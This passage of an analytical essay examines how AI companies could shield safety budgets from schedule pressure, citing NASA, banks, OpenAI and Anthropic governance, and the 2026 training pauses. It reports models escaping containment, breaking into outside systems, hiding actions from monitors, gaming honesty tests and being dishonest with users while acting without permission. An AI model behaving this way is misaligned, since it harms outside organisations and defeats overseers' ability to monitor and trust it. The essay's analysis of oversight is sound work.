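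The hardest test of the new independence came in June 2006, when NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, partly because he thought a delay would leave too little time for the remaining flights before the shuttle retired in 2010. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

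I think the reform partly worked in this case. The objection reached the person at the top, in writing, and he had to explain in public why he was overruling it. Nothing like that had happened over Columbia's foam. But schedule was still one of the reasons for flying, and an independent authority that reports to the chief executive can't change that if the chief executive is worried about the schedule.

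Eleven years later NASA had mixed the roles again. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) examined three linked programmes building a new rocket, a crew capsule and their ground systems. Some officials meant to oversee engineering and safety independently also held jobs in the programmes, where they managed resources and faced cost and schedule pressure. GAO compared this to the tension that had contributed to the loss of Columbia. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Warns NASA to Avoid Management Mistakes*, NASA replied that the double roles had been "understood and successfully implemented", but it planned to separate them as the programmes moved into testing. It separated the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019.

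Nobody can say how many accidents these reforms prevented. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it had about a 68% chance of doing so without the reforms. NASA's record is better evidence of how safety staff lose their independence. Over half a century, the agency separated its safety staff from its programmes several times, and each time some of the money or the people gradually returned to the programmes. An AI company should expect the same, and might check every year whether the people guarding its safety budget have taken on other duties.

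### Compliance departments and internal auditors

Banks have worked on this problem for decades. In 2005, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, published principles for banks' compliance departments. Under these principles, a compliance department should have formal status, a head with overall responsibility, access to the information it needs, staff without conflicting duties, and adequate resources. The committee also warned against linking compliance officers' pay to the profits of the business line they check, but accepted linking it to the results of the whole bank.

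The committee's 2015 principles on bank governance go further for the chief risk officer, who should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. The bank should dismiss this officer only with the board's prior approval, and should generally make the dismissal public. An AI company could easily copy this dismissal rule. If it had applied at OpenAI, outsiders would at least know whether any of the safety leaders who left in 2026 had been pushed out.

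An independent department can do little without enough money, as TD Bank showed when it kept the budget for its anti-money-laundering controls flat. So the department needs a way to complain about its budget to someone above the executives.

Jonas Schuett proposes one such route in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, usually through an audit committee, and assess whether the company manages its risks properly. In the usual model of corporate control, business managers manage the risks of their own work, risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. Schuett argues that internal auditors could find weak safety practices at AI companies, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

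An internal auditor could compare what the company promised its safety teams with what they received each week, and tell the directors about any chips that went to a late model. She wouldn't control the safety budget herself, and would probably audit it less well if she did, because she would be checking her own decisions. Schuett concedes that auditing slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditing works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. That last condition is hard to meet at an AI company, where the people best able to judge an alignment experiment mostly work on the teams being audited.

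### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created this committee in May 2024, the same month the company disbanded the Superalignment team. Its four original members included Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Along with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns (OpenAI).

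The attorneys general of California and Delaware reinforced this in October 2025, as a condition of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that supervises the company. He isn't a director of the company, but UNB reported that he has "full observation rights", which let him attend its board meetings and see all its safety information.

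OpenAI's description of the committee covers safety evaluations, safety and security processes, and model launches, but does not mention compute, staff or money. Kolter could hear about the safety budget if the company's directors discussed it, but the committee has no published right to approve it or to stop managers from diverting it.

The committee's power over releases may protect some of the budget indirectly. A manager gains nothing by taking chips from the testers if the committee will then refuse to clear an untested model. This works only if the committee is willing to refuse and managers believe it is. This power protects only work that a release depends on. If managers took all the chips from a five-year alignment project, the next model's test results would look the same, and the committee would have no reason to delay the release.

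It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release. Kolter, who leads it, declined to say in an interview with the Associated Press, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025). The best-known release it reviewed is o1, which it allowed despite many staff members' doubts. That decision may have been right, but keeping refusals secret makes them much less of a deterrent, since most of the company's managers won't know about them either.

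### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic divides control of safety between an executive, the board and a trust. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models when risk assessments bear on those decisions. Of the posts in the policy, this one comes closest to controlling a safety budget. But the policy sets no amount, doesn't define "sufficient", and doesn't give the officer an explicit right to refuse a transfer of safety resources.

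The officer has also held a second senior job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder who was also its chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another cofounder, who was then the chief technology officer. Someone that senior can protect a budget much better than a junior compliance officer could. But GAO criticised NASA for almost exactly this combination, and it leaves the officer to settle any conflict between safety and research by himself.

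The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and on the plans that follow from them. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, with one exception. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are already causing most of the danger, both bodies must approve the report, so either can veto it. That veto is over whether a risk is acceptable and doesn't give them control over how the company divides its chips.

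The Trust has five seats and acts mainly through the board majority that it elects and can remove. Financial Express notes that the Trust doesn't manage daily operations, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also briefs the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards.

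None of this gives the trustees a stated right to see the safety budget, although they could presumably ask about it at a briefing. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers described a right to advance notice of certain important board actions. A three-week loan of chips between two teams would hardly qualify, because the board wouldn't normally vote on it.

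Even the Trust's majority on the board would probably depend on the founders' consent. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the nominee. If the other six directors split evenly, the deciding vote would therefore belong to somebody the founders had accepted.

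AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned before the share sale that stockholders could apparently overrule the Trust. Based on the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can do so, and adds that the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters less if the founders care more about safety than the trustees do, which is possible, but it still makes the Trust a weak check on the founders.

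The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board gets less attention but may be the more promising body. It has two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board (Anthropic). Two people can decide by telephone in an afternoon, so the company could require their consent for large transfers without holding up urgent work. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have seen the committee or the Trust stop a transfer of safety resources, and the Trust's only visible use of power has been to choose directors.

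### Paying executives to protect it

A company can also leave control of the budget where it is and change what its executives gain by taking money from it. Microsoft tried this for cybersecurity in 2024, after a government review criticised it over a Chinese break-in to its email service. In May it announced that its top executives' pay would depend partly on security. From July, the board's assessment of each executive's security work determined a third of the individual-performance part of their bonus.

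The amounts are small compared with what executives earn from shares. If an executive has a $2 million bonus, 30% of it reflects individual performance, and a third of that depends on security, then $200,000 is at stake. If she also holds $40 million in shares, she would gain the same amount from a launch that raised the share price by half a percent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million, about half what he would otherwise have got, but his total pay rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards.

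Such a bonus may still influence executives who dislike being marked down by their own board. For a safety budget, it would probably work better if it depended on something directors can count, such as whether testers got the days they were promised. Paying for good test results would be a mistake, because the executive could improve them by testing less. Deferred pay suits dangers that take longer to appear. After the 2008 financial crisis, international standards called for banks to defer 40 to 60% of senior executives' bonuses for at least three years, so that the bank could withhold the money if the profits proved illusory. An AI company could also defer bonuses and withhold them if a hurried release went wrong.

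### Objections to an independent safety unit

A separate safety unit can lose touch with the engineers, as Boeing's compliance office did. NASA had a similar problem. During Columbia's last flight, the team that assessed the foam strike had the right expertise but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The accident board considered this the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the damage. NASA had also handed much of its safety work to a contractor in the 1990s and lost experienced engineers of its own, which left its remaining safety staff less able to challenge anyone. A larger independent budget alone would not have fixed either problem. An AI company could keep researchers' knowledge current by rotating them between its safety unit and its product teams. However, a researcher who expects to return to a product team next year may not want to offend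 its manager.

Directors mostly know what managers tell them, which can be wrong. When the Columbia board started its inquiry, NASA's first briefings described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. Investigators with full access later found that this wasn't true. OpenAI's committee also gets its safety briefings from the company's leaders. Directors can rely less on managers by employing an analyst who reads the compute logs directly, or by meeting safety researchers without their managers present. Anthropic has more limited channels of this kind. Staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and at least one director receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Embedded evaluators could also give directors information.

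I worry most that engineers may treat safety as someone else's job once a separate unit has the money for it. There is little direct evidence of this at AI companies, but an engineer who sees a model behaving oddly might leave it to the safety team, which is busy and didn't see it happen. Banks try to avoid this problem by keeping business managers responsible for the risks they take, regardless of what the compliance department does. Similarly, an AI company could have its product teams pay for the safety work involved in building a model, such as training it to follow instructions, while the board protects funding for final tests, monitoring and long-term research. The directors would then have to watch the product teams' spending too, because a head of product with a late model could cut her own team's safety work and use the separate budget to justify it.

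## Can safety conditions make the schedule wait?

A safety condition is a requirement that a company must meet before it trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. Such a condition changes what a manager gains by taking resources from safety work. Suppose the tests of a new model need 400 chip-weeks and the testers have 100 chips, so testing takes four weeks. If the launch date is fixed, a manager can borrow half the chips and still launch on time, with half the tests done. If the model can't launch until the testers finish, borrowing half the chips makes testing take eight weeks and delays the launch by four. A manager in a hurry would do better to lend the testers another 100 chips, so that they finish in two weeks.

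She could also save time by weakening the condition, for instance by asking for an easier test or an exception. A condition therefore protects safety funding only while meeting it is easier than changing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their own conditions. In 2026 both also paused training or held back models, sometimes at considerable cost. They did so mostly because their leaders chose to, rather than because a condition required it, and usually after something had gone wrong.

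### Google's error budgets

Google has used a condition of this kind for its online services for years, and its engineers described it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A service with a target of working 99.9% of the time may fail for the other 0.1%, which gives it an "error budget" of 43.2 minutes every 30 days. Developers may launch new features until outages use up the budget. Launches then stop, apart from urgent fixes, until the service is back within its target.

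Suppose skipping a two-day test would raise the chance of a 50-minute outage by 10 percentage points. Such an outage would use up the whole budget. If Google counts failures over the previous 30 days, launches would stop for 30 days, until the outage no longer counted. Skipping the test would therefore save two days but cause an average of three days' delay, so even a developer who cares only about speed should run it.

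This works because outages are frequent enough to count and mostly do limited harm. AI companies can't set a monthly allowance for catastrophes, and a month without one is little evidence that the risk is low. They could count smaller events instead, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, but first they have to notice them. OpenAI didn't know that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers complain about an outage within minutes, but companies have to look for AI incidents, and a limit on them would give staff a reason not to.

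A safety condition needs one measure of when it applies and another of whether the company has met it. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a measure of when a condition should apply. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would define the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, along with other tests.

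Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Measuring whether the safeguards are adequate is even harder. For the first level, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, and it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

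### Conditions the companies wrote, and how they loosened them

Several AI companies have promised to halt development or deployment if they can't manage a model's risks, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

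On paper this protects security work very well, because an understaffed security team would delay training. In practice, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

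The clause has a reasonable basis, since a long delay at OpenAI may protect hardly anyone if criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model. But it ties OpenAI's standards to those of a less careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 90 out of 100 and the rival's rated 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement to avoid a meaningful increase in risk is supposed to prevent that, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival makes the world more dangerous.

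In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that could block a release, on the grounds that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In 2024, a safety researcher reportedly thought GPT-4o had crossed the persuasion threshold. If a similar dispute arose now, the researcher would have no grounds under the framework to stop the launch.

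Anthropic's policy had one fairly clear success under commercial pressure. In February 2025, members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was finishing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic then released the model slightly late.

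The testers of GPT-4o also had about a week, but OpenAI kept its launch date. Anthropic delayed its launch, and its safety team could cite company policy in support of the delay. Under that policy, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model or postpone its release if the model had reached the next danger level and the company couldn't apply the required protections immediately. Even so, the decision to wait was Amodei's, and he called it "painful".

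Anthropic loosened the policy a year later. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has long argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would lead the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

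This change weakens the protection for safety funding when that protection is most needed. Under the old pledge, managers who underfunded the security team risked a halt at any time. They now run that risk mainly when the company is well ahead, which is when they have the least reason to make cuts.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Moved to safety | Continued |
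|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face attack, and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks for models meant for release, longer for the largest run | Compute for alignment and monitoring | Smaller training runs and some work on Astra |
| Anthropic's August transfer | Followed break-ins by Claude during security tests | Several weeks for riskier training environments | About 150 product engineers | Work outside the paused environments |
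| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Agents that attacked the company's own containment, with no staff figure published | Public services |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Release cancelled | No published figure | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, and plans to reuse the base model |
| Anthropic's delayed pre-training | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks | More than 100 further staff | Use and sale of existing models |

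After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then examined each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning as only part of this slowdown, which brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

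OpenAI required stricter isolation for anything involving Astra. Many jobs had to wait until engineers could move them into the new environments, and the company moved safety and alignment jobs first. As quoted by thezvi, Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. Neither he nor OpenAI gave an amount, so it is unclear whether the shift was large compared with the company's ordinary safety budget.

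OpenAI also introduced a condition for individual training runs. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives managers a reason to pay for accurate monitoring, because a cheap monitor that often raises false alarms could repeatedly interrupt training. The rule could also tempt managers to make the monitor less sensitive.

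The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to escape from one system to another, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and restarted on 1 October.

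In a separate case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later versions.

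This is the clearest case in 2026 of safety tests stopping a release. But OpenAI hadn't published a score that the model had to reach, and Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also lost relatively little by canceling, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. The episode shows that tests can influence a launch, but here safety and commercial interests both favored canceling.

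### Anthropic's staff transfers and its January date

In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need a pause for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios. But by the end of the month it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A review of 141,000 evaluation runs had already found that Claude had broken into three organisations.

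The 150 or so product engineers Anthropic reassigned in August were about 3% of its staff. Taking people from product teams slows new features more than it slows the next model, so this transfer had little effect on capability research. Product engineers can probably help more with computer security than with alignment experiments, which need specialised experience.

The transfers that Anthropic announced on 30 November involved teams closer to frontier model development. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others were now following, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. With the August transfer, the total is more than 250 people, or about 5% of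 the workforce, if everyone stayed in their new jobs.

Amodei announced at the same time that pre-training of the next model would start in January instead of November. Anthropic needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its files from theft. In its October prospectus, the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month over model theft, which may have been the same delay. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

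Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks out of 26, the other 20 weeks would bring about as much progress as 40 weeks at the old speed.

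Whether the delay changed the company's plans is harder to establish. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pre-training one set of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose such a public deception. The company's training schedule from before the decision would settle the question, especially alongside chip usage logs from November and December.

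The staff transfers don't settle whether Anthropic has permanently enlarged its safety budget. During a delay in pre-training, the pre-training team has less urgent work, so lending engineers to safety disrupts its work less than usual. The date the engineers return would be more informative. If they go back as soon as training restarts, Anthropic will have used a quiet period well, but the increase will have been temporary.

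Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and other safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Safety researchers would therefore have the company's best model for research to themselves for up to two weeks, adding to their resources without giving them more chips.

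The wait is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, the wait would cover about 12% of the time. It also ends after a fixed period, whatever the safety researchers have found, so capability researchers gain nothing by helping them finish sooner. A rule that kept the model out of capability research until its evaluations were complete would give capability researchers a reason to help, though it would also put more pressure on the evaluators to approve the model.

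### Safety cases before training

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about development and deployment.

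On 29 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for building safety cases for frontier training. A team might argue, for example, that a training run won't cause harm outside the company because the model can't reach the internet, and because monitors would catch it if it did. Each claim needs evidence, which could come from attacks on the company's own containment for the first and drills with staged escapes for the second. If a manager has taken the chips needed for those attacks, the first claim has no support and the run can't start. But with an ordinary test, a team that searches less thoroughly will usually find fewer problems and may get its approval sooner.

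Suppose the team estimates that containment fails in one run out of 100 and that the monitors miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, one run in 2,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. The rate could be higher, because a model capable enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitors. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A good safety case would have to examine how safeguards could fail together, which takes more work than testing each one separately.

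OpenAI's guidelines call for manual reviews of training data, records that agents can't alter, and a system that pauses a run automatically. They also suggest thresholds that would block a run if models too often recognised that they were being tested. Senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, have to approve the run, and the guidelines ask staff to write down any dissenting views beforehand.

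The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or public deployment. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. It hasn't said which missing evidence would stop a run.

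thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a much more capable AI. He worries about arguments that list the known dangers and answer each one, because the list may be incomplete. He would also require approval from the board and from technical staff, and would count an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stopped it. That last change matters for funding, because a company that counts only successful escapes will see no incidents until its defences fail, and may conclude that it can afford a smaller safety team.

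### Binding rules or leaders' discretion?

A safety condition binds a company if someone wrote it down beforehand, a particular result triggers it, and the people in a hurry can't lift it themselves. None of the delays in 2026 clearly came from a condition that met all three requirements.

OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest to showing that safety conditions can make the schedule wait. The company's framework already included a Critical threshold when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it. OpenAI then introduced stricter controls, and many jobs stopped until they met them. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

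OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for almost four weeks, so those two days are less alarming than they look. The larger weakness is that OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in mid-August, though it had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. It was therefore deciding what the safeguards had to achieve while its most valuable model was on hold for them. The safeguards may have been good enough, but a company in that position has an obvious interest in setting a standard it can meet soon.

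The conditions for ending the September pause were even looser. OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were sufficient, and announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had found in an earlier pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those fixes may not have been a condition for restarting, and no published rule required an outsider to approve the restart.

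The companies present their discretion as a strength. Altman told Heath that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". OpenAI says it decided to pause without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. If so, a rule that reacted only to incidents would not have triggered it. Written conditions can also become outdated. Axios notes that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

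In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Pacing, he wrote, doesn't mean halting training. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took a similar view of the August pause and called it a positive sign.

Critics doubt that the companies will give themselves enough time. Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, complained that OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to limit the incidents. He thought it should train only if it could guarantee that its models wouldn't interfere with other people's systems. That standard would make safety work indispensable, but an absolute guarantee may be impossible, and the standard would then amount to a ban on the training. thezvi doubts Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic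 can't build AI safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that it can't.

The leaders also had other reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort, but that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. The week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. These pressures don't make the delays insincere, but the leaders might not delay again once the pressures fade.

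Anthropic's timing was also favourable, because a company gives up less by waiting when its main rival is waiting too. thezvi had argued in September that Anthropic was in a position to hold back because it had a clear edge with its newest model while OpenAI was being cautious. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't punish it much, although a single day's price also reflects other news.

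The delays of 2026 are therefore good evidence that frontier companies can put safety ahead of a schedule. Once weak security was delaying training, both companies gave security more people or computing power, as one would expect if safety conditions protect funding. There is much less evidence that either company would do the same if a rival were ahead, there had been no recent incident and its model were already late.

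### Work that no condition tests

Even a binding condition, like the OpenAI board committee's power over releases, protects only the work needed to meet it. The stoppages of 2026 were mostly about models escaping, theft and monitoring failures. Engineers who work on those problems can now point to a training run that depends on their work, but researchers studying how to control systems that don't exist yet have no such run to point to.

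A strict condition may even make her position worse. When a training run is waiting for security repairs, the company might move her onto them, and the transfer would count as an increase in safety work. The Superalignment team's research was vulnerable in this way because no release depended on it. A company can protect such work by reserving staff and compute for it and forbidding managers to use them to meet the conditions for the next launch.

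Within the tested areas, people will concentrate on what the test measures. If a run needs a certain honesty score, engineers may train the model until it reaches that score on familiar questions, even if it still lies in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's guidelines offer some protection against this, such as stress tests and checks for whether a model recognises an evaluation. A company could also keep some tests secret from the training team and replace them regularly. But new tests take months of skilled work, and managers have little reason to pay for a harder one when their models still pass the old one.

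## What can laws, auditors and insurers require?

The European Union comes closest to regulating AI companies' safety budgets directly. Companies that follow its code of practice for the most capable models agree to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money and compute, though the code sets no amount. American state laws mostly require companies to publish how they handle dangerous models. Amodei has proposed letting the government block models that aren't safe enough. Courts can make a careless company pay for the harm it causes, and an insurer could charge it higher premiums before any harm occurs.

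If a company with a late model shortened its safety testing from four weeks to one, these approaches would treat the cut quite differently.

| What the rule reaches | Example | Status | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget | EU code of practice | Voluntary, with a binding law behind it | The company may have to justify it to regulators |
| Disclosure | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | Illegal mainly if the company had promised more time |
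| The safety result | Amodei's power to block models | Proposal | No launch if the model fails, but a short test may miss the problem |
| Liability | Lawsuits, mandatory insurance | Lawsuits possible now, insurance mandate only proposed | Damages if harm follows, or a higher premium |

### The European duty to provide resources

Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), companies that sign promise that their management bodies will "oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible for risk. These resources, which include staff, money, information and compute, must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing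 the risk, so a company could easily argue that its current budget is enough.

A more specific appendix on testing requires that testers get enough compute to repeat their experiments, enough engineers to fix faulty tests, and enough time. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of appropriate time for most risks and methods. That is four working weeks, compared with about one for GPT-4o's testers. But the 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, so a company could count weeks of preparation done before the model is finished, such as the rehearsals for GPT-4o.

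Companies must also bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate time and access. A company may skip this if its model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

The code's model arrangement also bars the executive who monitors risk management, such as a chief risk officer, from running research or product development. Anthropic made its chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which would not fit this arrangement if the Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive who monitors risk management.

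The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the code. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon signed the code or signalled that they would, while Meta refused and called it overreach, according to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act (Zacherl, 2025, in *Code of Practice*).

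Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the preceding year, or $1.05 billion for a company with revenue of $35 billion. In the earlier example, cutting three weeks of testing gained a company about $390 million in revenue. The maximum fine would outweigh that gain only if the company thought the chance of being fined that much was at least 37%.

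The Commission's AI Office would first have to find out about the cut. Signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and hand over this information on request, so the office could ask how many days the testers were due and how many they got. The public gets much less information, because companies publish summaries of their risk assessments and safeguards only where these are needed to manage risk, and they don't have to publish what they spent.

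### What American prosecutors ask

The US Justice Department has no equivalent rule for AI companies, but its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, revised in September 2024, covers compliance resources. Prosecutors use this guidance when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They ask whether compliance staff have enough resources, and whether managers have refused requests for more, and why. They also compare the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect risks.

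These would be good questions to ask about OpenAI's Superalignment team, because managers routinely refused its requests for chips. But prosecutors ask them only when investigating a possible crime, and underfunding alignment research is not a crime. TD Bank's flat budget became a criminal matter because American banks have a legal duty to run an adequate programme against money laundering. If Congress created a similar duty for frontier AI companies, prosecutors could ask them the same questions.

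### What the states require

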